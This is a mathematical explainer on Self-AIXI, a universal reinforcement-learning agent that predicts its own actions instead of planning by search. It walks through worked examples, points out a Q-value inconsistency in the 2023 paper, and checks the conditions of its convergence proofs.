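# Self-AIXI and universal agents that learn a model of their own policy

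## How AIXI learns and plans

AIXI is a theoretical agent in general reinforcement learning, which studies how an agent should act to earn reward in a world it knows almost nothing about beforehand. Marcus Hutter built it by combining Ray Solomonoff's scheme for predicting any computable sequence with the decision theory rule of taking the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI learns an average of many models of its environment. Before each action, it searches through every action it could take and every response it could receive. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and researchers use it mostly as a standard for judging other agents.

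*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposed Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI that works without AIXI's search. Self-AIXI also learns to predict its own actions, and it chooses the next action that looks best, assuming it will keep behaving as predicted. Whether it ends up as good as AIXI is a mathematical question that depends on what AIXI can learn from experience and what it can miss.

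### Histories, policies and value

At each time step, the agent takes an action a from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept e, consisting of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. The history h is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of each action after a history, and an environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h a) of each percept after a history and action. Together, the policy and environment determine the probability of every possible history.

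Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) drops this assumption, as work on AIXI generally does. The environment may react to something the agent did a thousand steps ago, hide most of its state, and contain traps the agent cannot escape. Because the whole history can matter and it only grows, no situation ever recurs exactly, so the agent cannot learn by returning to the same state and trying something else.

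Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Under geometric discounting, each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is the expected discounted reward from there on:

V(π, ν | h) = (1 − γ) · E[ rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … | h ]

The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the next reward carries a tenth of the total weight, and everything beyond the next 44 steps carries less than a hundredth. The Q-value, Q(π, ν | h, a), is the expected discounted reward from taking action a now and following π afterwards. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

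V(π, ν | h) = Σₐ π(a | h) · Q(π, ν | h, a)

Q(π, ν | h, a) = Σₑ ν(e | h a) · [ (1 − γ) r + γ V(π, ν | h a e) ]

The first equation gives the value of a policy as the average of its Q-values over the actions it might take. The second gives a Q-value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the resulting history, averaged over percepts. Both equations appear in this form in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Catt and colleagues print the second equation without the factor 1 − γ, which their own definition of value requires. The optimal value V∗(ν | h) is the highest value that any policy can reach in ν after h.

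### The mixture environment

An agent that knew the true environment, μ, could simply compute the best policy for it. AIXI does not know μ. It starts with a countable class M of candidate environments and gives each candidate ν a positive prior weight w(ν). The mixture environment ξ is their weighted average:

ξ(e | h a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(e | h a)

After each percept, Bayes' rule adjusts the weights:

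w(ν | h a e) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h a) / ξ(e | h a)

Suppose two candidate environments have weight 0.5 each, and the first gave the observed percept probability 0.9 while the second gave it 0.3. The mixture probability was 0.6, so the first environment's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75. AIXI conditions on its own actions but treats only percepts as evidence when it updates these weights. Self-AIXI also uses the actions as evidence, to update a second mixture, which is over policies.

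In Hutter's original agent, the class M contains every environment that a program can compute and some that a program can only approximate from below. The agent's prior gives environment ν the weight 2^−K(ν), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, reserve the name AIXI for the agent with this class and prior, and write AIξ for the agent with an arbitrary class and prior. Catt and colleagues call both AIXI, which is convenient because most of the proofs don't depend on the details of the class.

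The simplicity prior limits the total prediction error. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) shows that, for any fixed sequence of actions, the expected squared differences between the true percept probabilities and the mixture's, summed over all time, are at most K(μ) · ln 2. Because this total is finite, the number of bad predictions is limited. If the shortest description of the true environment μ is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 693, however long the agent lives.

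### Expectimax

AIXI is the policy that is optimal for the mixture environment. To find its action, one plans by expectimax, which alternates a maximum over actions with an expectation over percepts, down to the horizon. For a horizon of two steps, and leaving the discount aside, AIXI takes the action a₁ that attains the outer maximum in

maxₐ₁ Σₑ₁ ξ(e₁ | h a₁) · maxₐ₂ Σₑ₂ ξ(e₂ | h a₁ e₁ a₂) · (r₁ + r₂)

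The planner works backward from the last action. For every pair of a first action and a first percept, it works out which second action would be best and how much reward it would bring. It then averages over first percepts and finally compares first actions. A longer horizon adds more layers of the same kind, each multiplying the number of futures to examine, and the infinite-horizon agent is the limit as the horizon grows.

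A small repeated task shows why the order matters. Each round offers two actions, L and R. A round that begins with L earns 0.4, R followed by R earns 1, and R followed by L earns 0. An agent that knows these rules and plans by expectimax first works out what it would do after R. It would choose R again and earn 1, so opening with R is worth 1, compared with 0.4 for opening with L. Expectimax values the first action by the best continuation available, even if the agent has never chosen that continuation before.

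Now suppose AIXI is uncertain about the rules, and M contains a generous environment, which is the task just described, and a barren one, which is the same except that R followed by R earns 0. Let w be the weight on the generous environment. For a single round, opening with R is worth w and opening with L is worth 0.4, so AIXI opens with R only if w exceeds 0.4.

Trying R, R has more to offer over many rounds, because it reveals which environment is the true one. Expectimax accounts for this without any special provision, because the inner probability ξ(e₂ | h a₁ e₁ a₂) already includes the weights as updated after the imagined percept e₁. Veness and colleagues point out that the planner will therefore recommend an information-gathering action whenever the information is expected to bring enough extra reward.

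### Dominance and merging

The bound on prediction error concerns one percept at a time. The convergence proofs for Self-AIXI need agreement about the entire future, and they get it from a property called dominance. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, and one term of the mixture is w(μ) times the true environment. So for every sequence of actions and percepts

ξ(e₁ … eₜ | a₁ … aₜ) ≥ w(μ) · μ(e₁ … eₜ | a₁ … aₜ)

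If the true environment μ has a prior weight of one in a thousand, the mixture assigns every sequence of events at least a thousandth of its true probability.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if dominance holds, then with probability one the total variation distance between the mixture's forecast and the true one shrinks to zero as the history grows. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here the events may concern the whole infinite future, such as "the reward falls below 0.2 infinitely often".

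The proof, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out step by step, follows the ratio of the true probability of the history so far to its probability under the mixture. Under the mixture this ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present one. Dominance also caps it at 1/w(μ), and a bounded martingale converges. The distance between the two forecasts equals the expected remaining change in the ratio, divided by twice its present value. That expected change goes to zero, and on histories that the true environment generates the ratio stays bounded away from zero, so the distance goes to zero too.

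Agreeing about the whole future is harder than agreeing about the next step. QuantEcon simulates two observers with opposite prior beliefs about a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point, but the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future is still 0.23. The Blackwell and Dubins theorem does not cover this case, because a smooth prior over all possible biases gives probability zero to a bias of exactly 0.65. The observers come to agree for another reason. AIXI gives every candidate environment a positive weight, so it avoids this problem if the true environment is among the candidates.

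The values of one policy in two environments differ by at most the total variation distance between the futures it produces in them. Under merging, the mixture's estimate V(π, ξ | h) therefore approaches the true value V(π, μ | h). In Leike's terms, the agent learns the value of its own policy.

These results hold only on histories that π and μ actually produce together. The theorem compares two forecasts, along such a history, of what will happen if the agent keeps following π. An agent that has opened every round with L will predict the result of L very well but may be entirely wrong about R. Questions about histories that the agent's own behaviour produces are called on-policy, and questions about histories it would not produce are called off-policy. Bayesian learning is reliable on-policy, but choosing the best action is partly an off-policy problem because it requires knowing what the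 rejected actions would have brought.

### What counts as optimal

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, so no policy has a higher value in the mixture environment ξ. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter characterised intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Catt and colleagues define Legg-Hutter intelligence as the weighted sum of a policy's values over all environments in M. This sum equals the policy's value in ξ, so AIXI also has the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence.

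AIXI's ranking as the most intelligent agent depends on how the environments are weighted. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that for every AIXI there is another universal mixture under which it scores almost 0 while some other policy scores almost 1. This mixture puts nearly all its weight on a single environment in which that particular AIXI earns nothing. A similar argument shows that any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score close to the maximum under some universal mixture. Leike concludes that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective. That seems right for comparisons across priors, but agents with the same ξ, such as AIXI and Self-AIXI, can still be compared.

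Asymptotic optimality is a more objective standard because it judges a policy by its value in the true environment. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if, in every environment μ of the class, the gap V∗(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h) goes to zero along the policy's own history. Strong asymptotic ε-optimality requires only that, with probability one, the agent's value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value. In the weak version of asymptotic optimality, only the average gap over time must go to zero, so the agent may keep making mistakes at an ever lower rate.

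The self-optimizing property is related to these notions but is off-policy, meaning that it concerns histories generated in the true environment by a policy that need not be AIXI. If some sequence of policies approaches optimal performance on those histories for every environment in the class, then AIXI also becomes optimal on them. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists classes that meet this condition, such as bandits (repeated choices between arms with unknown payoffs) and ergodic Markov decision processes, where no mistake is permanent. It also includes the result that no universal agent can be self-optimizing in general. Catt and colleagues add that there may not yet be a widely recognised class that meets the condition under geometric discounting.

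### Why AIXI can stop exploring

In 2004 Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that the key to his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They call this somewhat surprising, since people normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploration against reward in a principled way.

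This can happen with the generous and barren environments. Suppose each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, with no discounting within a round. Playing L forever earns 4 in total. Trying R, R once and then keeping whichever proves better earns 10 if the environment is generous and 3.6 if it is barren, so its expected total is 10w + 3.6(1 − w). This beats playing L forever only if w is above 0.0625. Suppose w is 0.05 and the environment is in fact generous. AIXI plays L, and because both candidates predicted the resulting 0.4 equally well, w stays at 0.05. AIXI therefore makes the same choice in every later round and earns 0.4 a round instead of 1. A more patient agent has a lower threshold (about 0.0066 if each round counts 0.99 times as much as the last), but the threshold never reaches zero.

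AIXI's Bayesian calculation is correct. Given its weights, it should expect a loss from the trial, and it predicts its own future accurately. If another policy had made the trial first and AIXI had then taken over with that history, AIXI would have played R, R from then on. This is the sense in which self-optimizing is an off-policy property.

A better prior would fix AIXI's problem in this example, but Lattimore and Hutter prove more generally that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal across all computable deterministic environments, at least for computable discount functions. Their proof starts with an environment where "up" always earns 1/2 and "down" earns 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must at some point stop playing long runs of "down" there. They then change the environment after that point, so that a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of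 1 on every further "down". With γ = 0.9, a run of three is enough. The policy never makes such a run, so it receives exactly the same percepts as in the original environment and stays at a value of at most 0.5 when 0.81 is available. Kim and Lee attribute a stronger statement to the same theorem, that no deterministic policy is even strongly asymptotically ε-optimal for any ε below 1/4.

Randomness can solve this problem, because an agent that sometimes acts at random will eventually make the run of three. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes a stochastic agent called Inq that is strongly asymptotically optimal. The same thesis also shows that any asymptotically optimal agent eventually becomes incapacitated, because it has to try everything to be sure of missing nothing, including any traps. Lattimore and Hutter note that, oddly, an agent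 stuck in an inescapable state still counts as optimal under the definition, since no policy could do better from there.

Catt and colleagues argue that asymptotic optimality is too strong a standard for Self-AIXI, because AIXI itself lacks it and the agents that have it come to harm. They instead set out to prove that Self-AIXI's value in the mixture environment approaches AIXI's. An agent that always plays L, with a weight of 0.05 on the generous environment, already meets this standard.

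## How Self-AIXI predicts itself and chooses an action

AIXI chooses each action by running a new search from the current history. Catt and colleagues call this wasteful because the agent discards the work it did in the previous search. An agent that learns a policy keeps some of that work in a form it can reuse with little computation.

Practical systems already learned to predict their own actions. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, searches ahead before each move, using a neural network to propose promising moves. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose. The next search starts from better proposals and finds better moves, which become new training targets. Researchers use the term "distillation" for this transfer of search results into a learned policy. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, also learns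 the model that it searches with, so nobody has to program in the rules of the game. Catt and colleagues describe such systems as predicting their own policy improvements. They add that the method works well in practice but is motivated purely by heuristics, with little theory about when it leads to optimal behaviour.

No universal agent worked this way before Self-AIXI. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) view Self-AIXI as an extreme case of distillation, in which a self-model interacting with an environment model replaces planning entirely. They suggest that this arguably also describes human planning, because people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

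### The mixture policy

Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture environment ξ and adds a mixture policy ζ, its self-model. It starts with a countable class P of candidate policies, gives each policy π a prior weight ω(π), and predicts its own next action with the weighted average:

ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) · π(a | h)

Once it has acted, Bayes' rule adjusts the weights:

ω(π | h a e) = ω(π | h) · π(a | h) / ζ(a | h)

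*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that only actions change these weights. The percept e appears on the left of the second formula because it becomes part of the history. Percepts still affect the self-model indirectly, because a candidate policy may respond to them. For example, if a candidate always plays R after a high reward, the agent's action after a high reward counts as evidence for or against that candidate.

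Suppose there are two candidate policies. Policy A plays R with probability 0.1 at each step and L otherwise, while policy B plays R with probability 0.9. If their weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the self-model predicts R with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. If the agent then plays R, B's weight rises to 0.3 × 0.9 / 0.34, or about 0.794, and A's falls to 0.206. The self-model now predicts R at the next step with probability 0.735.

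Self-AIXI treats its past actions as evidence about its own policy and extrapolates from them to predict what it will do. Its decision rule is fixed, so in principle one could apply the rule to any imagined future history to find out what the agent would do there. But each of those decisions would require comparing actions again, and working through all of them would bring back the search that Self-AIXI is meant to avoid.

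The theory leaves the choice of P open. If P contains every computable policy, ζ becomes a Solomonoff predictor that takes the agent's own actions as its data. Catt and colleagues argue that such a predictor is powerful enough to represent internally the steps by which the agent evaluates and improves its behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues allow a slightly more general self-model, which doesn't have to be an explicit weighted average but must belong to the class and dominate every policy in it, in the same sense that the mixture environment dominates the true one.

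Catt and colleagues also consider the separation between the two mixtures a safety advantage, because one can inspect the agent's beliefs about its own policy separately from its beliefs about the world. They do not test this, and they concede that interpretability is no longer guaranteed if a black-box predictor replaces the Bayesian self-model. They expect people to use such predictors in practice, so the agents people actually build may lack this advantage.

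### One full cycle

Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q-value under the mixture environment and the mixture policy:

π_S(h) = argmaxₐ Q(ζ, ξ | h, a)

This Q-value is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts, in an environment that behaves as ξ predicts. With a horizon of two steps and no discounting, Self-AIXI takes the action a₁ that attains the maximum in

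maxₐ₁ Σₑ₁ ξ(e₁ | h a₁) · Σₐ₂ ζ(a₂ | h a₁ e₁) · Σₑ₂ ξ(e₂ | h a₁ e₁ a₂) · (r₁ + r₂)

Self-AIXI's formula averages over a₂, weighted by ζ, whereas AIXI's expectimax formula maximises over a₂. A longer horizon adds more averages but no more maxima, so Self-AIXI optimises only the action it is about to take.

For each available action, the agent uses ξ to predict the percept that would follow, uses ζ to predict its own next action, and continues in this way to the horizon. This gives an expected reward for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest. If several actions tie, Kim and Lee let it choose among them at random. The environment then returns a percept. The agent adjusts the weights of the environments according to how well each one predicted the percept, and the weights of the policies according to how well each one predicted the action. The next cycle starts from the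 longer history and the updated mixtures.

Like AIXI, Self-AIXI updates its environment weights on imagined percepts when it plans, so it can also recognize that an action would bring useful information. AIXI assumes that it will make the best use of whatever it learns, while Self-AIXI expects to use information only as far as its self-model predicts. Policies A and B ignore percepts, so an agent whose self-model contains only these two would expect to behave the same way in the generous and barren environments, and would see no value in finding out which one it is in.

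### Improving on the prediction, then learning the improvement

The value V(ζ, ξ | h) is what the agent expects to earn if it simply behaves as its self-model predicts. By the Bellman equation, this is the average of the Q-values over all actions, weighted by the probabilities that ζ gives them. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so

maxₐ Q(ζ, ξ | h, a) ≥ V(ζ, ξ | h)

According to the agent's own models, taking the best action now and then returning to its predicted behaviour is at least as good as following the predicted behaviour throughout. In reinforcement learning, this is called a policy improvement step. Catt and colleagues liken it to the way agents act under TD(0), a method that moves each value estimate toward the latest reward plus the estimate for the next step. Those agents also choose each action by a single maximisation over their current estimates.

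Self-AIXI's chosen action then becomes data for its self-model, ζ. When the agent chooses a better action than ζ predicted, ζ shifts toward policies that would have chosen that action. This can raise the value the agent expects from its future behaviour, and the next improvement step starts from this updated expectation. Catt and colleagues describe the agent as predicting its own small improvements. Meulemans and colleagues call this property self-learning awareness, because an agent that has seen itself improve can predict that it will keep improving.

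Self-AIXI searches only for the best next action, but it counts all the rewards that would follow under its predicted behaviour, whereas a planner with a horizon of one step would count only the next reward. Meulemans and colleagues explain informally how repeated short searches can produce long-range planning. Suppose an agent searches k steps ahead and relies on its self-model for everything after that. At first, the self-model doesn't reflect the search. Once it has learned to predict the choices that a k-step search produces, the values at the end of the search already reflect k further steps of planning, so the agent in effect plans 2k steps ahead. The self-model can then learn to predict the choices that this deeper planning produces, and the process repeats. With one-step choices like Self-AIXI's, the effective depth grows by one step each time.

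This argument assumes that the self-model ζ predicts well in every situation the search considers. But ζ learns only from situations the agent has been in, so it may be badly wrong about what the agent would do after an action the agent never takes. This is the off-policy problem again, applied to the agent's knowledge of itself, and it is why proving convergence to AIXI requires further conditions.

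MuZero also improves on a learned policy and then trains the policy to predict the improved choices, but it searches many steps ahead and stores an approximation of what it learns in a neural network. Self-AIXI reduces the search to a single comparison of actions and updates its self-model by exact Bayesian inference. Catt and colleagues compare the agents as follows, along with DQN, which learns Q-values directly without a model of its environment.

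| Agent | Learns a policy or distils search into one | Plans by search | Learns an environment model | Bayes-optimal | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-AIXI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DQN | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

The "yes" for Self-AIXI under "Bayes-optimal" overstates the case, because Self-AIXI at best becomes Bayes-optimal in the limit. A poor self-model can make its early choices worse than AIXI's.

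Catt and colleagues expect a practical benefit because Self-AIXI needs on-policy Q-values, which they say are typically easier to estimate than the optimal Q-values AIXI needs. An agent can estimate on-policy values by simulating or observing its usual behaviour, whereas optimal values depend on finding the best continuation after every action. Calculating Self-AIXI's Q-values exactly would still require averaging over every possible future.

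### Two readings of the Q-value

The 2023 paper is inconsistent about what Q(ζ, ξ | h, a) means. Catt and colleagues first define a Q-value as the value of following a policy after the history has been extended by the action a. When they come to Self-AIXI, however, they write it as a weighted sum over policies and environments:

Σ_π ω(π | h) · Σ_ν w(ν | h) · Q(π, ν | h, a)

Here the policies have the weights they had before the action a. In a footnote, Wyeth and colleagues call these coefficients incorrect, because they leave out the update on the latest action. With that update included, the formula becomes

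Q(ζ, ξ | h, a) = Σ_π ω(π | h a) · Σ_ν w(ν | h) · Q(π, ν | h, a)

where ω(π | h a) = ω(π | h) · π(a | h) / ζ(a | h)

The environment weights can stay the same because Self-AIXI doesn't treat its actions as evidence about the environment, but the policy weights have to change because the candidate policies predict actions. Wyeth and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the Q-value directly as a sum over possible futures, in which the probability of each later action depends on the whole history before it, including a.

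With fixed weights, the agent evaluates R by predicting how it would behave next from what it believed about itself before playing R. With updated weights, it first revises those beliefs as if it had just played R. The two-step task shows that the two methods can lead to different choices. This application of the task is the report's own example and does not appear in any of the papers.

Suppose the agent knows the rules of the task and counts only the reward of the current round. Opening with L has a value of 0.4. Opening with R gives a reward of 1 if the agent plays R again and 0 otherwise, so its value is the probability of a second R. The agent's self-model contains the policies A and B from above, with weights 0.7 and 0.3.

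With fixed weights, the probability of a second R is 0.34. Opening with R is therefore worth 0.34, which is less than 0.4, so the agent plays L. With updated weights, imagining the first R raises B's weight to 0.794. The probability of a second R becomes 0.206 × 0.1 + 0.794 × 0.9, or about 0.735, so the agent plays R. AIXI still values R at 1.

With updated weights, the agent opens with R whenever B's weight is above about 0.06. With fixed weights, it opens with R only if B's weight is above 0.375, so the two readings lead to different first actions over a wide range of beliefs.

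The example also shows that the theory requires the reading in which the weights are updated. Policy A earns 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37 in an average round, and policy B earns 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.85. An agent that behaves as its self-model predicts should therefore expect 0.7 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.514. The policy improvement step requires the best available action to be worth at least this much, and Catt and colleagues rely on that inequality in their convergence proof. The inequality fails with fixed weights, where the best action is worth only 0.40, but holds with updated weights, where it is worth 0.735.

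The fixed weights fail here because they treat the second action as independent of the first. Much of the expected 0.514 comes from rounds in which the agent plays R twice, and in nearly all of those it behaves like B. A calculation that assumes the first R but keeps A's weight at 0.7 does not account for this.

Wyeth and colleagues conclude that the fixed-weight formula is probably not what Catt and colleagues intended, since it conflicts with the rest of their paper. Kim and Lee define the Q-value as the expected return given the history and the action, which agrees with the version that uses updated weights. From here on, Q(ζ, ξ | h, a) means that version.

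### Taking one's own action as evidence

Wyeth and colleagues connect the two readings to a dispute in decision theory. Causal decision theory values an action by what it would cause. Evidential decision theory values it by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it. Meulemans and colleagues describe the best action in this sense as the one that would be the best news. Playing R is evidence that the agent was behaving like policy B all along, though it doesn't turn the agent into B. Self-AIXI with updated weights counts this evidence, which makes it an evidential decision theorist. With fixed weights, Wyeth and colleagues write, it would be a kind of one-step causal decision theorist. The term "one-step" fits because the fixed-weight formula leaves out only the evidence from the action under consideration. Later imagined actions are still connected in the formula, since each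 candidate policy in the sum chooses all of them.

The best-known disputes between the two theories concern actions that are evidence about something outside the agent, such as what a similar agent will do. Self-AIXI's actions are evidence only about its own later actions, which makes the evidential reading easier to accept here. Consistency also favours this reading. Once the agent has played R, Bayes' rule gives B a weight of 0.794 under either reading, so an agent that evaluated R with fixed weights would be relying on a forecast of its own behaviour that it would drop as soon as it acted.

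A more serious worry is that the agent misidentifies the cause of its action. Self-AIXI plays R because R has the highest Q-value, not because it follows B, and neither A nor B chooses actions by Q-value. The mistake is harmless in the two-step task. After a first R, a second R is worth 1 and L is worth 0, so the agent is certain to play R again, and the self-model's probability of 0.735 is merely too low. In other cases, the policies that best explain an unusual action may poorly predict what the agent would do next.

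Suppose the self-model also contains a policy C, which always plays L. C has a weight of 0.99, and A and B share the remaining 0.01 in the same proportions as before. The agent is then almost certain that it will play L. But when it imagines playing R, it rules out C, because C never plays R, and B again has 0.794 of the weight. Opening with R is therefore still worth 0.735, and the agent plays R despite its prediction. If the weights stayed fixed when the agent imagined playing R, R would be worth only 0.0034.

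The value of an action that the agent rarely takes can thus depend entirely on policies with very little weight. Here those policies happen to make opening with R look good. The two-step task can become a trap if they instead predict L after a first R, because opening with R then looks worthless and the agent stays with L.

If C had all the weight, the self-model would give R a probability of zero, and updating on R would require dividing by zero. Meulemans and colleagues face the same problem with a different agent, which uses a single mixture to predict both actions and percepts. They require the mixture to give every history a positive probability, and note that including one uniformly random candidate ensures this. For Self-AIXI, including a uniformly random policy in P gives every action a well-defined Q-value wherever the mixture environment gives the history a positive probability.

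### The two-step task over several rounds

When the self-model contains only A and B and the agent still values one round at a time, Self-AIXI plays R twice in the first round and earns 1. This improves on the behaviour it predicted for itself. The two actions also raise B's weight from 0.3 to 0.972, so the self-model now predicts behaviour closer to what the agent did. At the start of the second round, the agent values opening with R at 0.897, up from 0.735, and the reward it expects from behaving as predicted has risen from 0.514 to 0.837.

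Further rounds change the estimates little. The value of R approaches 0.9 and the expected reward per round approaches 0.85, which are policy B's figures, although the agent earns 1 every time. The agent acts as AIXI would from the first round on, but its estimate of R never reaches AIXI's because no policy in its class P always plays R. The 2023 convergence proofs exclude this case by assuming that P contains Self-AIXI's own policy.

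## The 2023 convergence proofs and their conditions

Catt and colleagues argue that if P contains Self-AIXI's own policy, Self-AIXI's value approaches AIXI's. First, the self-model learns to predict the agent's actions. Once it predicts them well, the best single action is worth hardly more than the behaviour the self-model predicts. Finally, an agent that can gain so little by changing one action must be close to AIXI in value. The first two steps are sound after one small repair, but the last requires a condition about actions the agent doesn't take. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this condition holds but do not prove it.

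### The self-model learns to predict the agent

Lemma 14 of the 2023 paper applies the merging theorem to policies instead of environments. If Self-AIXI's policy π_S has prior weight ω(π_S), the self-model ζ gives every sequence of actions at least ω(π_S) times the probability that π_S gives it, whatever the percepts. Including π_S in the policy class P is difficult because π_S depends on ζ, which depends on P.

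Suppose the prior weight is 0.01 and Self-AIXI never breaks ties at random. Then the product of the probabilities that the self-model assigns to the agent's actual actions never falls below 0.01. Each time the self-model assigns the chosen action a probability of one half or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most six times in the agent's life.

The Blackwell and Dubins theorem gives the stronger result that the proof needs. Let D(h) be the total variation distance between two forecasts of the future after history h, both using the mixture environment ξ. In one forecast the agent follows π_S, and in the other it follows ζ. On histories that π_S produces, D(h) goes to zero with probability one. Since D(h) never exceeds 1, its expected value goes to zero as well. The same holds in any other environment, because both forecasts use the same percept probabilities, which cancel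 in the ratio used by the theorem. The theorem gives no rate, so none of the results below bounds how long convergence takes.

### The one-step gap vanishes

The one-step gap is the amount the agent expects to gain by choosing its next action well and then returning to its predicted behaviour:

one-step gap(h) = maxₐ Q(ζ, ξ | h, a) − V(ζ, ξ | h)

To show that this gap vanishes, Catt and colleagues set the best Q-value equal to V(π_S, ξ | h), the value of following Self-AIXI's policy at every step from h onward. The two are not equal in general, because the best Q-value counts only one choice by Self-AIXI, followed by ζ's predicted behaviour. In the first round of the two-step task, with policies A and B in the self-model, the predicted behaviour had a value of 0.514 and the best Q-value was 0.735, but the agent earned 1.

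An inequality is enough to repair the proof. At each later history Self-AIXI again takes the action with the highest Q-value, which is worth at least as much as the behaviour ζ predicts there. Replacing ζ by π_S one step at a time therefore never lowers the value, and

V(ζ, ξ | h) ≤ maxₐ Q(ζ, ξ | h, a) ≤ V(π_S, ξ | h)

The one-step gap is thus at most V(π_S, ξ | h) − V(ζ, ξ | h). Two policies' values in the same environment differ by at most the total variation distance between the futures they produce, so the gap is also at most D(h). The gap's expected value goes to zero on the histories that Self-AIXI produces in ξ, as Catt and colleagues claim.

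### From one step to the whole future

A policy is optimal if it has no one-step gap at any history, because no change at any point would improve it. Self-AIXI's gap vanishes only on the histories it produces, and Lemma 15 is meant to bridge this difference.

Write G(h) for the total gap, V∗(ξ | h) − V(ζ, ξ | h), which is how far the predicted behaviour falls short of AIXI's value in ξ. The proof splits G(h) into two parts. One is the one-step gap, and the other is the difference between AIXI's best Q-value and the best Q-value under ζ. This second part is at most the largest difference between the two Q-values of any one action. For a given action, both Q-values include the same immediate reward, so only the discounted gap at the next step remains:

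G(h) ≤ one-step gap(h) + γ · maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h a) · G(h a e)

Catt and colleagues leave the factor 1 − γ out of their Bellman equation, but the cancellation also makes this omission harmless here. Kim and Lee prove an inequality of this kind for any policy, environment and history, without taking expectations.

Suppose that the expected one-step gap, averaged over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in ξ, stays below β from some time on. If the maximum over actions were always attained by the action the agent takes, the expected total gap at each time would be at most β plus γ times the expected total gap one step later. Let δ be the supremum of these expected total gaps. Then δ ≤ β + γδ. No gap exceeds 1, so δ is finite and we can subtract γδ from both sides to get δ ≤ β/(1 − γ).

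But the maximum may fall on an action the agent would never take. To deal with it, Catt and colleagues assume that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy", meaning that for some α with 1 + α < 1/γ, and from some time on,

E[ maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h a) · G(h a e) ] ≤ (1 + α) · E[ G(h a e) ]

On the right, a is the action that the agent takes. On the left, it is the action that leaves the largest gap. The same calculation as before now gives

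δ ≤ β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

With γ = 0.9, α must be below about 0.111. If β = 0.001, the bound is 0.01 when α = 0, about 0.018 (0.001/0.055) when α = 0.05, and 0.1 when α = 0.1. As long as α stays fixed, the total gap still goes to zero, because merging drives β to zero.

Catt and colleagues state the lemma for a single policy, which generates the histories and whose value is compared with AIXI's. They then apply it to two policies, using π_S to generate the histories and comparing ζ's value with AIXI's. This is valid if the off-policy condition also concerns ζ's values on π_S's histories, as in the version above, because the inequality for G(h) holds at every history and therefore still holds when averaged over any distribution of histories.

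The proof uses ζ for the values and π_S for the histories, and it would not work with either policy alone. If ζ also produced the histories, the one-step gap would have to vanish on them, but Lemma 14 proves this only for π_S's histories. Using π_S for the values as well would require its Q-values for actions that the agent rejects, and merging doesn't show that these agree with ζ's.

Meulemans and colleagues extend the theorem to agents that search several steps ahead and use a single mixture for actions and percepts. They state the condition in the mixed form and add two dominance requirements. The mixture must dominate the distribution over histories that the agent's policy produces within the mixture, and that distribution must dominate the true one.

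Self-AIXI's policy is worth at least as much in ξ as the behaviour that ζ predicts, so its shortfall from AIXI is at most G(h). This completes the proof of Theorem 16, which states that the expected difference V∗(ξ | h) − V(π_S, ξ | h) goes to zero over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in ξ.

### What the off-policy condition demands

The left side of the condition is at least E[G(h a e)], because the action with the largest gap leaves at least as large a gap as the action the agent takes. The condition limits how much larger the left side can be. With γ = 0.9, the expected gap after the worst action may exceed the gap on the agent's own path by less than 11.2%, and with γ = 0.99, by less than 1.02%. So if the agent is patient (γ close to 1), its self-model can be only slightly worse on histories outside the agent's own path than on those along it.

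The condition also becomes stricter as the agent improves. When the gap on the agent's path goes to zero, the expected gap after the worst action must also go to zero. The self-model must therefore come to predict nearly optimal behaviour even after mistakes that the agent never makes.

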